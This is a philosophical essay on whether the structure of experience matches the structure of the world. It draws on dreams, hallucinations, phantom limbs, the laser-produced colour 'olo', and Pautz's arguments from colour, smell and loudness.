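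Even if this is right, it only weakly supports the claim that the structure of experience has to match the structure of the world. The structure inside the machine might be a computer program. Some part of the program makes one end of the lemon appear on the left, but that part need not be to the left of anything. The engineers could have stored the data in many other orders and changed the wiring to suit. If any relation inside the machine can count as matching "left of", the match is close to the empty kind that Newman described.

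Raleigh also admits that his proposal can't cover every imaginable case. The neurons of a brain floating in empty space might, by an extraordinary coincidence, fire exactly as they would if the brain were seeing a lemon. There would be no machine or anything else outside the brain for it to perceive.

Some philosophers go further than Raleigh and treat actual hallucinations as illusions about real objects. VandenHombergh counts Farid Masrour among them in *Hallucination as Perceptual Synecdoche*. In Masrour's example, John hallucinates a pink elephant in the bare corner of his room. Masrour suggests that John is seeing the room and misperceiving it as "pink-and-elephantine-in-the-corner". The man with a fever would likewise be misperceiving his duvet. But Byrne and Manzotti point out that completely blind people can also have vivid visual hallucinations, even though they can't see a room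 to misperceive.

Dreams raise the same difficulty. Henri Bergson thought that people dream of flying when they notice in their sleep that their feet are not touching the ground. Even if that is sometimes true, the sleeper's contact with the mattress can't explain the layout of a dreamed street, such as why the bakery is to the left of the chemist's.

### Descartes' painter

In the *First Meditation* (1641), René Descartes worried that he might be asleep, since he had often dreamed that he was sitting by the fire in his dressing-gown when he was in bed. But he reasoned that dreams, like paintings, recombine things that the dreamer might have met before. Painters who invent sirens and satyrs "simply jumble up the limbs of different animals" rather than create entirely new natures. He concluded that even if he was dreaming, such things as eyes, heads and hands must at least exist.

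Descartes immediately weakened this claim. A painter might invent something unlike anything seen before, but the colours in the painting would still have to be real. By the same reasoning, he argued, perhaps even eyes and hands are imaginary, and only simpler and more general things, such as extension, shape, quantity, place and time, have to be real.

The weaker version is more interesting for the structure of experience, because place and time give an experience its layout and order. If a dreamer can arrange shops in a row only because the world contains things in space, then even the strangest dreams inherit a match with the world's structure. The painter comparison also fits the fact that a dream as a whole can fail to match anything. A dreamed street may combine shops from different towns, just as no real creature matches a painter's siren.

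The argument's weak point is its comparison with paint. A painter needs real pigment because a painting is made of it, but a dream isn't made of the things it is about. It may need only a brain that can produce the right activity, however the brain acquired that ability. David Hume thought that a person who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade. If so, the mind can supply an element it has never experienced, apparently by using the relations among those it has experienced. Descartes himself went on to suppose that a powerful deceiver might have given him the appearance of extension and shape when neither existed.

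We need research on dreams to find out whether people ever dream of basic qualities they have not encountered, because the painter comparison cannot settle this. Finding that they never do would support the view that dreams inherit their match with the world through learning. If they sometimes do, evolution could still have built those qualities into the brain.

### Dreams as experience of the past

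In *Mind-Object Identity*, Manzotti (2019) turns the painter comparison into a theory of experience. He argues that a person's experience of an apple is the apple itself, not anything in the brain. This seems impossible when someone dreams of an apple she ate yesterday, since that apple is gone. Manzotti replies that we always perceive things as they were some time before our brains respond to them. We see the moon as it was about a second ago and the sun as it was eight minutes ago, and a star we see may no longer exist. Since the delay has no fixed limit, he sees no reason it could not last for years. On this view, the woman asleep in her dark bedroom is experiencing the real bakery as it was before it closed.

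Manzotti explains mixed-up dreams as the delayed, joint effect of things seen at different times. He imagines seeing a pink building one day, an elephant the next and a flying bird a week later. A year afterwards, the three produce a joint effect in his brain, and he dreams of a pink flying elephant. He counts the building's pink, the elephant and the bird's flight as one physical object, spread out in space and time.

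Byrne and Manzotti defend a similar account of hallucination without claiming that experiences are identical with objects. They point out that we already accept some scattered objects, such as constellations, and that a flock of birds can look like a single thing. If someone hallucinates a flying pig, the object she experiences might consist of a pig she once kept and the wings of her parrot. Usually no particular pig stands out, in which case the object is an "amalgam" of many pigs that looks like one. In *Some Hallucination is Experience of the Past* (2020), Barkasi also argues that dreams and some hallucinations are experiences of objects perceived in the past.

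These views are most plausible when the hallucination is of a particular person. *Hallucinating real things* (2014) points out that Macbeth's dagger was no particular dagger, but when he hallucinated his old comrade Banquo, the object of his hallucination was Banquo himself. Byrne and Manzotti hold that even the dagger is made up of real daggers Macbeth had come across.

The theory can be tested, which is a point in its favour. Manzotti says it would fail if anyone hallucinated something whose basic ingredients were not part of the world they had lived in. Byrne and Manzotti predict that people blind from birth can't experience phosphenes, the flashes that other people can see when no light enters their eyes, and they think the evidence supports them. But these tests bear on whether experience draws its materials from the past. Someone could accept that it does and still say that the dreamer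 is aware only of a product of her own memory, since an experience can come from past objects without being an awareness of them.

The comparison with starlight also fails for structure. Light from a constellation takes years to arrive, but it preserves the pattern in which the stars appear from here. In the dream of the pink elephant, the wings seem to be attached to the elephant, though no wings were ever attached to one. The parts may be real, but the relation between them is new. Byrne and Manzotti accept that the object of a hallucination typically looks different from how it is, as when many pigs look like one. So even if they are right that there is always a real object, its layout need not match the layout of the experience.

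Marvan and Polák (2022), in *Neurocentrist identity theory and neuro-phenomenal typing*, object to Manzotti's view that experiences are identical with objects. If he were right, similar experiences should go with physically similar objects. Drawing on work by Adam Pautz, they argue that similarities among experiences instead follow similarities among brain responses, even in ordinary perception. If they are right, naive realists face the same problem.

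### Tracking representationalism

Tracking representationalists, such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, can accept that dreams and hallucinations have the same structure as perception and that nothing present has that structure. They hold that the properties an experience represents fix what it is like, and that it represents whatever its type of state normally detects. When the clasp pulls the needle of the hiker's compass round, the compass still represents her as walking east, because such a reading normally indicates that direction. Similarly, the dreamed awning looks red because the dreamer is in a type of state that normally detects red surfaces, although there is no red surface in the room.

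This view is appealing partly because of what we find when we examine our own experiences. Tye says that if we stood in front of a tapestry and paid close attention to our visual experience, we would find only the tapestry and the colours its parts seem to have. If the felt character of an experience consists in such properties, a hallucination can have the same character by representing the same properties, even if nothing present has them.

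Tracking representationalism blocks the last step of the argument. If experiences of red and orange are alike because of the properties they represent, then similarity among colour experiences should correspond to similarity among colours. A dream can put a colour in the wrong place without changing how that colour is related to others. On this view, an experience need not match the world at the moment it occurs, but it is part of the nature of experience that similarities among experiences match similarities among the properties they represent. The view also implies that experience depends on the past if what a state normally detects depends on how it evolved or how the person learned to use it.

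The main difficulty with hallucinations is that people seem to be aware of particular things, not only of properties. Nicolai pointed at a figure. If his experience represented only properties, such as a human shape and a distance of ten paces, it is unclear why he seemed to see *that* figure. Tye once suggested that a hallucination has the same kind of content as a perception, but with a gap where the object should be. Hallucinating would then be like saying "That is a goat" while pointing at nothing. Byrne and Manzotti object that such a statement is neither true nor false, because it doesn't specify how the world would have to be. Other philosophers count it as false or inaccurate. Tye later gave up his proposal, mainly because he found it hard to make sense of the gap.

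The content could instead be a description, such as "there is a human figure ten paces away". That avoids the gap, but it makes illusions harder to explain. Suppose distorting mirrors and odd lighting make a yellow rectangular pad on the right look like a white square pad on the left. The viewer sees the yellow pad even though the description doesn't fit it, so something other than the description must determine which object she sees. Mark Johnston suggested that hallucinators are aware of a complex property that nothing in front of them has, and that they mistake it for a thing. But it is hard to explain how anyone could mistake a property for a dead person standing in the room.

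These objections concern the figure more than its structure. Whichever account of the missing object is right, the experience can still represent a human shape at a certain distance, with the head above the shoulders. A brain that has never had any contact with the world poses a more serious problem. Its states would have nothing to detect and so, on the usual version of the view, would represent nothing. Raleigh notes that Dretske and Tye accept that such a brain would therefore have no experiences, even if it were an exact copy of the brain of someone looking at a lemon.

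The match between spaces that tracking representationalists promise also depends on facts about ordinary perception. They claim that the likenesses among colours or smells come from the world, and they have to give up that claim if no properties of surfaces or chemicals fit those likenesses.

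## What shapes the content of dreams and hallucinations

When an experience doesn't match the scene, something else has to explain its structure. Dreams take much of their structure from waking life. The patterns in some hallucinations seem to come from how nerve cells are laid out and connected. Experiences that a person's own past can't explain, such as feeling a hand despite being born without one, are harder to reconcile with the idea that experience got its structure from the world.

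### What dreams keep from waking life

In 2010, the philosopher Jennifer Windt defined dreams as "immersive spatiotemporal hallucinations". The dreamer seems to be present in a scene that is arranged around her point of view and seems to be happening now. The dream of the woman who sees her old street fits this definition, because the bakery is to the left of the chemist's from where she seems to stand. The definition doesn't show that every experience in sleep has a layout, because feeling only a vague dread while asleep would not count as a dream.

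The ways in which dreams are often bizarre give some idea of which relations survive in them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers look for discontinuities, such as a sudden jump in the story; incongruities, such as George Clooney turning up in the dreamer's kitchen; and people and objects that are vague or undefined. A discontinuity disturbs the order in which things follow one another. An incongruity can leave the layout of a scene intact, since Clooney may still be sitting at the table with the window behind him, but it disturbs the kind of order that Helmholtz thought sensations preserve, in which certain things regularly occur together.

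At the end of the *Meditations*, Descartes used this difference to answer his own worry that he might be asleep. He noted that people in dreams suddenly appear and disappear, whereas when he was awake he could tell where the things he saw came from and connect them with the rest of his life. Thomas Hobbes replied that someone might only dream that they had checked this. That is a good objection to using coherence as a test for being awake, but dreams are still less coherent than waking experience.

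All of this relies on what people remember after waking. In *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming and waking*, LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018) measured eye movements during the dream itself. Our eyes glide along with a slowly moving object when we watch it, but they usually move in jumps when we try to follow one we only imagine. LaBerge and his colleagues wanted to know which of these the eyes do when someone watches a moving object in a dream.

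Seven people took part, all of whom had at least three or four lucid dreams a week, meaning dreams in which they knew they were dreaming. When participants realised in the sleep laboratory that they were dreaming, they gave an agreed eye signal. They then held out a thumb in the dream, followed the thumbnail with their eyes as it moved slowly in a circle or along a line, and signalled again. They also did the task awake, once with their eyes open and once with their eyes closed while imagining the thumb. Six of the seven managed the task in a dream, producing 27 dream trials in total.

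In the circle task, people's eyes spent about 22 percentage points more of the time gliding when they followed a dreamed thumb than when they followed an imagined one. The difference between a real thumb and an imagined one was about 25 points. The recordings showed the shapes people had traced in their dreams, including an infinity sign. When one woman imagined the moving thumb during a lucid dream instead of watching it, her eyes went back to jumping.

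So the dreamed space in these trials kept its normal connection with the eye muscles. When the thumb seemed to move left, the sleeper's eyes turned left, though they were closed and had nothing to follow. Dreams share this connection with waking perception, while imagination mostly lacks it, which is some evidence against the view that dreams are a kind of daydream.

The experiment was small, and its participants were exceptional dreamers who had practised the task before going to bed. It also doesn't show that dreaming and seeing are exactly alike. In the circle task, the eyes made about 0.5 more jumps per second in dreams than in waking perception. This difference was not significant in the team's main test, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.94 jumps per second, so a small difference is quite possible. Not all eye movements in sleep follow a dreamed scene, since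 newborn babies and people blind from birth also have them.

One participant happened to dream that he was practising the task in the laboratory, without realising that he was asleep. His eyes glided 91 per cent of the time and made no jumps. This suggests that the result does not depend on being lucid, though it is only one trial.

Everyone in the experiment had spent years watching and moving their hands. The layout of their dreams could have come from that experience or from the way human brains evolved, and the eye recordings aren't enough to determine which.

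### Tunnels, spirals and lattices

Some hallucinations look like nothing the person is likely to have seen. One observer in a 1913 report saw a vast number of rings, apparently made of fine steel wire, which turned clockwise and then receded into a deep tunnel. People see similar patterns after taking LSD or marijuana, under some anaesthetics, in flickering light, when something presses hard on their eyeballs, and as they fall asleep or wake up. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver sorted these patterns into four classes, which he called "form constants": gratings, lattices, honeycombs and chequerboards; cobwebs; tunnels and funnels; and spirals.

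Different people see the same few patterns for very different reasons, so the patterns probably don't come from personal memories. *Geometric visual hallucinations, Euclidean symmetry and the functional architecture of striate cortex* (Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues, 2001) traces them to V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The patterns move with the eyes but keep their positions relative to each other, and people can see them in a sealed dark room. *What geometric visual hallucinations tell us about the visual cortex*, a shorter account of the theory, adds that the patterns usually appear in both eyes. A source in the brain would explain this better than a source in one eye.

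The explanation starts with V1's map of the visual field, in which neighbouring points mostly activate neighbouring cells. The map is stretched, however. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are packed most densely at the centre of gaze, and their density falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance from it. Cells in V1 are spread about evenly. If each cell from the eye gets an equal share of V1, the centre of gaze takes up far more of the cortex than its size in the visual field would suggest.

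Let r be a point's distance from the centre of gaze and θ its direction from the centre. Bressloff and colleagues take the density of cells leaving the eye to be 1/(w₀ + εr)², where w₀ and ε are constants that they estimate from anatomical data. The point's position (x, y) in V1 is then

x = (α/ε) ln(1 + εr/w₀), y = βrθ/(w₀ + εr),

where α and β are also constants. Away from the centre of gaze, εr is much larger than w₀. With suitable units, the map then simplifies to

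x = ln r, y = θ.

A ring around the centre of gaze has constant r, and therefore constant x, so it becomes a straight line in V1. A ray pointing outwards from the centre has constant θ, and therefore constant y, so it becomes a straight line at right angles to the ring's line. A logarithmic spiral, θ = a ln r for some number a, becomes the sloping line y = ax.

If V1 becomes active in straight stripes without input from the eyes, the person should see rings, rays or spirals, depending on the angle of the stripes. Rings at 5, 10 and 20 degrees from the centre of gaze have x values of about 1.61, 2.30 and 3.00, so they are evenly spaced in V1. Evenly spaced stripes therefore look like rings that get further apart towards the edge of the visual field, like the view down a tunnel.

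Bard Ermentrout and Jack Cowan proposed in 1979 how the stripes could form. In their model, active cells excite their close neighbours and suppress cells further away. Activity is normally low and even, but a drug might make the cortex so excitable that this state becomes unstable. A patch that happens to be slightly more active then excites the cells around it and suppresses those beyond them. This happens across the sheet of cells, so active and quiet regions alternate at regular intervals. These regions can form stripes, squares or hexagons, and squares and hexagons can account for some chequerboards.

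The 1979 model treated cells in V1 as if they signalled only position. It could not produce cobwebs or honeycombs, which look like networks of thin lines. Most cells in V1 respond best to edges at a particular angle, so Bressloff and colleagues added these preferences to the model. Cells less than half a millimetre apart connect with most of their neighbours. Longer connections join cells that prefer similar angles, and they tend to run in the direction of the preferred edge. Rotating a whole pattern of activity and the preferred angles of its active cells by the same amount does not change how the connections affect it. Bressloff and colleagues worked out which patterns can emerge from a network with this symmetry, and found examples of all four of Klüver's classes.

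The fit is impressive, but the model had some room for adjustment. Bressloff and colleagues let the longer connections stray at least 45 degrees from the preferred direction to favour patterns with continuous contours. Square patterns were unstable in the model, even though people report seeing them. They suggest these patterns may be brief transitional forms. They also describe images the model can't explain, such as a tunnel with the usual magnification reversed, drawn by someone on LSD.

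Experiments with flickering light support the idea that V1 is involved. Vincent Billock and Brian Tsou reported in 2007 that a real pattern next to a blank flickering area influences what people hallucinate in that area. People tended to hallucinate rays next to real rings, and rings next to real rays. Rings and rays seem to have no special connection in the visual field, but in V1 they are stripes at right angles to each other, which gives a reason why one should bring out the other.

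If the theory is right, a person with straight stripes of activity in V1 sees a spiral, so the experience is laid out differently from the activity in the cortex. Nothing in front of the person at that moment matches the spiral, but each part of it still appears where light would normally have to come from to activate the corresponding spot in V1.

It is less clear whether the spirals people see in geometric hallucinations reflect a structure inherited from the world. Bressloff and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations come from the circuits that normally detect edges and contours. Evolution and early vision presumably shaped those circuits to deal with the edges of real objects, but people could see spirals even if no spiral in the world had shaped them. Similarly, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the pitch of the squeal depends on the equipment and the room, not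 on what was said into the microphone. The parts of a geometric hallucination may be inherited from the world while the pattern is a by-product of how those parts interact.

### Limbs, walking and sight

Amputees often feel a phantom limb, a vivid sense that the missing arm or leg is still there. Their memories could explain this, but memory can't explain why some people born without a limb also feel one.

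Doctors have described phantom limbs in people born without the limb since at least 1836, but Funk, Brugger and Shiffrar (2005) noted that many researchers still doubted they were real. Some were so sure these phantoms were impossible that they did not ask their participants about them. Funk and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 per cent of people born without a limb have a phantom. According to *Changes in Sensorimotor Cortical Activation in Children Using Prostheses and Prosthetic Simulators*, the figure in postal surveys ranges from 8 to 18 per cent. People with unusual sensations may be more likely to return a questionnaire about them, so the survey figures could be too high.

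The best-known case is a woman whom Peter Brugger and his colleagues described in 2000. She was born without forearms or legs and had felt phantom limbs for as long as she could remember. When the team stimulated her cortex with magnetic pulses, she felt her phantom hand move.

In *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand*, researchers applied such pulses to four people who were born without a limb and had no phantom. The muscles in their stumps contracted, but they felt no phantom movement. An earlier test of one other person had the same result. The researchers also noted that amputees feel sudden twitches when they receive a pulse, whereas the woman never did and often felt her phantom hand move long afterwards. Her phantom may therefore depend on a different kind of representation in the brain. A skeptic could also argue that the delay makes it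 harder to be sure the pulses caused the movements she felt.

Longo, Long and Haggard (2012), in *Mapping the Invisible Hand*, accept that some people experience vivid phantoms of limbs they never had, and they describe two explanations. The sensory and motor areas of the brain may have an innate organisation that includes all four limbs, or people may form a sense of their own body partly by seeing the bodies of others. Under either explanation, the phantom still matches the structure of real bodies, whether those of the person's ancestors, if the organisation is innate, or those of the people around them, if it is learned by sight.

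The low numbers are a problem for the simplest version of the innate view. If everyone is born with a plan for two hands, most people born with one hand should feel a second. Perhaps they have the plan at birth but lose it when no signals arrive from the missing hand. Evidence against an inherited match would have to show that people regularly feel a kind of limb that no human body has, such as a wing.

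Some people who have never walked do so in their dreams, which raises the same question. In 2011, Saurat, Arnulf and their colleagues reported on dream diaries that 15 people with paraplegia had kept for six weeks. Five of the 15 had been paraplegic from birth, and all five moved their legs at will in some of their dreams. Dreams of walking were at least as common in the whole group as among 15 people without paraplegia.

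The researchers suggested that the brain has a programme for walking. They thought it might be genetic but more probably develops as a child watches other people walk. Newborn babies make stepping movements when someone holds them upright, so part of the programme may well be innate. The psychologist Roger Shepard thought dreams reveal regularities of the world that evolution has built into the brain, and dreamed walking would fit that idea.

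However, it is hard to know what these dreams are like. A dreamer who reports walking down a corridor may feel each leg swing and each foot land, or may just glide along at standing height. The second dream needs little more than the experience of moving through corridors in a wheelchair, with the viewpoint raised. A diary entry may not show which kind of dream it was, and five people are too few to show how common either kind is.

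Reports of visual dreams in people born blind are more controversial. In 2003, Helder Bértolo and his colleagues reported that people blind from birth had visual content in their dreams and could draw scenes from them about as well as sighted people. Nancy Kerr and William Domhoff replied that the drawings don't show that the dreams were visual. A blind person can learn by touch, movement and sound that a path runs between a house and a row of trees, and can draw that arrangement. Blind people also use words like "see" in everyday conversation, so these words in a dream report need not describe a visual experience.

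Kerr and Domhoff's objection is strong. It separates spatial layout from colour, which usually occur together in sighted people's dreams. Spatial layout is available through several senses, so someone who has never seen can dream of a house to the left of some trees, but colour is available only through sight. The drawings are good evidence that people blind from birth dream of layouts, but showing that they dream of colours would require reports of experiences that touch and hearing could not have supplied. Blind people can also have geometric hallucinations, but if they once had sight, light has already affected their visual cortex, so only people blind from birth can show whether visual experience needs any exposure to light.

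### A colour outside the normal range

Human daytime vision relies on three types of cone cell. L cones are most sensitive to long wavelengths, M cones to medium ones and S cones to short ones. Their ranges overlap so much that any light exciting the M cones also excites some of the others. The brain therefore never receives a signal from M cones alone in ordinary life, so nobody could be sure what it would look like.

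Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce that signal. They first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each participant's retina and identified each cone's type. A machine then tracked the eye's constant small movements and fired about 100,000 tiny pulses of laser light per second at chosen cones. Participants looked at a fixed point while a square about as wide as a fingernail at arm's length appeared next to it. When the machine aimed only at M cones, participants saw the square as an intense blue-green that the team named "olo".

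To test whether olo was outside the normal range, participants compared it with light of nearly a single wavelength, which gives the most saturated colours people can ordinarily see. The closest matches were teals between 501 and 512 nanometres. Every participant who made this comparison had to add white light to olo before the two colours matched. Adding white makes a colour less saturated, so olo must have been more saturated than the strongest ordinary teal. When the team aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, participants saw the laser's natural colour instead of the unusual colours.

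Only five people took part, and three of them had co-written the paper, though they didn't know which condition they were seeing. The isolation of the M cones was also far from complete. Fong and colleagues estimate that neighbouring cones caught about two-thirds of the light absorbed, so no one has yet seen the colour that a pure M signal would produce.

Most of the public argument was about whether olo counts as new. The NZ Herald quoted the vision scientist John Barbur as saying that it "is not a new colour" but a more saturated green. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), John Mollon, who studies visual perception, agreed that it was not a new hue. He added that people could perhaps see something similar by looking at the complementary colour for a while and then at a blue-green light. Fong and colleagues acknowledge other methods of this kind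 but say the effects fade quickly and are hard to measure.

The disagreement is partly about words. In *Novel Colour Experiences and their Implications*, Macpherson (2021) reserves the term "novel colours" for hues that people with normal colour vision do not experience in standard conditions. By that definition, olo is not novel. Participants called it "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", so they could easily place it among the hues they knew. As the science writer Philip Ball remarks, nobody will mix a paint so different from every other colour that we won't know what to call it.

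No surface or ordinary light makes people see the colour olo, so people can experience a wider range of colours than the world outside the laboratory ever makes them see. The structure of colour experience can therefore match the structure of the world for only part of colour space.

Yet olo still fits the order of the other colours. It lies beyond teal, in the direction that leads from grey through pale teal to strong teal. According to Mollon, this is because cells in the retina tell the brain the ratios between the responses of different cones, and the laser pushes one of these ratios higher than it normally goes. Similarly, a weather thermometer in a warm oven would give a higher reading than on any summer's day. The comparison is imperfect, because the oven really is that hot, whereas it is not obvious that anything in the laboratory has the colour that olo seems to be.

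Olo is still compatible with an inherited match between the structure of experience and the structure of the world. Neither the participants nor their ancestors had seen olo before, but the cells that compare signals from the cones presumably evolved because they helped animals tell real surfaces apart. People see olo when those cells receive a signal outside the range they evolved to handle.

### The missing shade of blue

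David Hume held that all our simple ideas are copies of impressions, the more vivid experiences we have when we perceive or feel something. He described an apparent exception himself, a man who has seen every shade of blue except one and can still imagine the missing shade. If someone lays out the other shades from darkest to lightest, the man will notice a wider gap where the missing one should be. Hume considered the case too unusual to make him give up his principle.

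Olo resembles the missing shade because the relations among familiar colours determine where both belong. But the missing shade lies between shades that the man has seen, whereas olo lies outside the range of familiar colours. The participants in Berkeley and Seattle also saw olo, when a laser stimulated their eyes, rather than imagining it. In Hume's terms it was an impression, so it does not contradict his claim that ideas are copies of impressions. Macpherson notes that most people say they can't imagine a colour they have never seen, which suggests that Hume's man may find it much easier to fill a small gap in a series than to extend the series past its end.

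Olo does count against a stronger claim, that people can experience only qualities they have met before, but so does any colour a person sees for the first time. A more interesting question is whether someone can experience a quality that her own senses cannot deliver. Vilayanur Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard described colour-blind people with synaesthesia, in whom one kind of experience automatically sets off another. A number printed in black, for example, might look coloured to them. Some said these colours were "weird" or "alien" and unlike those of real objects. Ramachandran and Hubbard suggested that the numbers activated colour areas in the cortex directly, bypassing the eyes, which normally limited the colours these people could see.

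If that is correct, a person's brain can be ready for colours she has never seen. Those colours would still match something in the world, through inheritance from ancestors with normal colour vision. But the evidence consists of a few verbal descriptions, and Macpherson recommends collecting much more detailed ones before drawing conclusions.

A reddish green would be stranger than olo. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but on the standard account nothing can look both reddish and greenish. In the usual map of colours, red and green lie on opposite sides of grey, so any route between them passes through grey or goes around it through blue or yellow.

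In 1983, Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida reported a way around this limit. They showed people a red stripe touching a green one and used an eye-tracker to keep the boundary at the same place on the retina. The boundary faded, as images fixed on the retina do, and the brain filled in the gap from its surroundings, red on one side and green on the other. Some people saw a pattern of tiny red and green dots, and others saw islands of one colour on the other. But some saw a colour they had never seen before, which several of them described as a reddish green. An artist with a large colour vocabulary was among those who could not name it.

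Po-Jang Hsieh and Peter Tse were sceptical. In 2005 they asked people to adjust a patch of ordinary colour until it matched the colour that had filled in, and people chose a brown. But they did not use an eye-tracker. Billock and his colleagues had used one in a version of the experiment published in 2001, and had also made the red and green equally bright for each person. Six of their seven observers reported the new colours, and the seventh saw grey. The six sometimes described a uniform mixture in which red and green were as obvious as red and blue are in purple.

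Billock's team did not ask observers to match what they saw to an ordinary colour, so some of them may have been seeing brown and describing it in an unusual way. If no ordinary colour matches, then an experience can combine red and green even though, as Macpherson reports, almost everyone accepts that no physical object could have such a colour. The combination would have come from the way the brain fills in a gap.

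## Mismatches in ordinary perception

Dreams, drugs, lasers and images fixed on the retina are unusual causes of experience, so they are weak evidence against a match between spaces. Ordinary perception, such as looking at fruit in daylight or smelling an orange, would provide better evidence, and Pautz argues in *Experiences Are Representations* that there is plenty of it. He claims that the physical similarity of two things is a poor guide to how alike they seem, and that the only good guide is the similarity of the brain's responses to them.

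### Colours, smells and sounds

Pautz compares purple grapes, a blue ball and a green leaf. The ball looks much more like the grapes than like the leaf. Each object has a reflectance curve, which shows the proportion of light its surface reflects at each wavelength. According to Pautz, no natural measure puts the ball's curve closer to the grapes' than to the leaf's, and if anything it is closer to the leaf's. He doesn't specify a measure, and three curves are a small sample. But hues in general raise a similar difficulty, which Pautz mentions in *Naïve Realism v Representationalism*. The visible spectrum runs in a line from short to long wavelengths, whereas hues form a circle. Violet and red light come from opposite ends of the spectrum, yet violet looks more like red than like the green in between.

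His main example from smell involves three molecules. R-limonene and citral both smell of citrus, and R-carvone smells of mint. But R-limonene is chemically closer to R-carvone, because both contain a ring of six carbon atoms, while citral is an open chain. Such cases are common. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* reports that molecules from five structural classes all smell of musk. One mirror-image form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, but some other mirror-image pairs smell alike. Sometimes a single molecule's smell changes as its concentration rises.

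The speech example concerns voice onset time, the delay between releasing a consonant and starting to vibrate the vocal folds. If an engineer gradually lengthens this delay in a recorded syllable, listeners hear /da/ until it reaches about 30 milliseconds, then /ta/. Lengthening it from 25 to 35 milliseconds therefore changes which consonant they hear, while an equal increase from 10 to 20 makes little difference.

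Loudness rises much more slowly than intensity. A simple tone sounds twice as loud each time its intensity rises tenfold, which is an increase of 10 decibels. If I is the intensity, L the loudness and k a constant, then

L = k × I<sup>log₁₀ 2</sup> ≈ k × I<sup>0.3</sup>.

A thousandfold rise in intensity therefore makes the tone only eight times as loud.

These examples do not all count equally against a match. A more intense tone still sounds louder, and a syllable with a longer delay never sounds more like /da/ than one with a shorter delay. As with the bowls of water, experience preserves order and distorts only ratios and equal steps, which ratings measure least reliably. The jump in speech may even roughly match a division in the world, because English speakers usually produce delays clearly shorter or longer than 30 milliseconds, depending on which consonant they mean.

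Even the order of experiences does not match the physical order for colours and smells, because the things that seem most similar are not the ones that are physically most similar. The order also fails to match for some complex sounds. Two tones played together are only slightly louder than one alone if their frequencies are close. If the frequencies differ by more than a certain width, called the critical band, the loudness of the tones adds up. Two pairs of tones can therefore have the same total intensity but differ in loudness.

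### Similarity in the brain

Most of the evidence that experience follows the brain more closely comes from brain scans. In *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, Brouwer and Heeger (2009) scanned five people looking at circular patterns in eight hues of equal lightness. Each pattern appeared for 1.5 seconds. The participants were not judging the colours, because during the scans they watched a stream of letters at the centre of the screen and pressed a button whenever a black K followed a white one.

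A computer program learned to identify the hue from part of the recordings and was then tested on the rest. Using activity in V1 from all five people together, it was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. To see how the patterns for different hues were related, Brouwer and Heeger reduced each pattern to two numbers that captured as much of the variation as possible and plotted these as a point. The points followed the order of the hue circle in V4 and a neighbouring area called VO1, but not in V1.

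Brouwer and Heeger also left one hue at a time out of the training data and used a model of colour-sensitive cells to identify the missing hue. In V1, average accuracy fell from 81 per cent for familiar hues to 45 per cent for new ones. In V4, accuracy did not fall significantly. This makes sense if V4 responds to a new hue with a pattern that lies between the patterns for neighbouring hues.

These results support only half of Pautz's claim. Brouwer and Heeger showed colours on a screen and compared the brain patterns with a colour space designed to reflect perceived differences. They did not compare either with the reflectances of surfaces, so the experiment can't show that physical similarity is a worse match. Their measure also counted only whether neighbouring hues had neighbouring points, so it is evidence about the order of the hues and not about the exact distances between them. In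 *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016) also found a hue circle in recordings from colour-sensitive cells in macaques, so the finding does not depend on human scans alone.

For smell, Pautz relies on a 2009 study by James Howard and his colleagues, who scanned the posterior piriform cortex, the back part of a brain area that receives signals from the nose. People rated smells as more alike when the patterns of activity there were more alike. The pattern for R-limonene, for example, was closer to the pattern for citral than to the one for R-carvone. Sagar and colleagues later studied three people's responses to 160 odours, each made of one kind of molecule. According to *Hot Off the Press* (2023), a research digest from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, most smell areas represented how the odours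 smelled rather than their molecular structure. The representation was more detailed in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, than in the piriform cortex.

Recordings from single cells complicate this picture. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024) recorded from neurons in people who were rating and identifying smells. *Single‐Neuron Responses to Odor‐Related Words in the Human Amygdala* summarises the results as showing that piriform neurons mainly encoded which chemical was present, while activity in the amygdala and hippocampus reflected how it smelled. Different parts of the piriform cortex may also encode different things. *Indistinguishable odour enantiomers* describes earlier work by Jay Gottfried and colleagues in which the front part encoded molecular structure and the back part perceived quality.

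So there is more than one kind of similarity in the brain, just as there is more than one kind in the stimulus. Brouwer and Heeger could identify colours most accurately from V1, but the structure of its patterns didn't match that of colour experience, and researchers had to look elsewhere in the brain to find one that did. If Pautz may pick the brain area that best fits experience, his opponents can fairly ask to pick the physical property that best fits it.

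He has a partial answer, because changes in the brain seem to affect how things smell even when the molecules stay the same. In *The role of piriform associative connections in odor categorization*, Bao, Raguet and colleagues (2016) tested people with two citrus, two minty and two woody odours, and gave them baclofen, a drug that weakens connections within the piriform cortex. The drug made the brain patterns for two smells of the same category harder to separate, and the size of this effect predicted changes in how well people could tell such smells apart. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it shows only that the brain affects how finely people distinguish smells. It doesn't show that the brain could make citrus smell of mint.

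### Two arguments against naive realism

Pautz uses the mismatches against naive realism. If the colours of the grapes, ball and leaf constitute what seeing them is like, and those colours are simply reflectances, the experiences should resemble one another in the way the reflectances do. A naive realist can reply that colours and smells are properties of objects that depend on reflectances and molecules but aren't identical to them, so they could have similarities of their own.

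Pautz calls the resulting problem "irregular grounding". On this view, surfaces with similar reflectances would have very different colours, and molecules with different structures would have similar smells, for no reason. A tone's loudness would have doubled with each tenfold rise in intensity before there were any ears, and nothing would explain why doubling it took a tenfold rise rather than a twentyfold one. Pautz thinks we should prefer a theory on which these properties depend at least partly on our brains, because the dependence is then more systematic.

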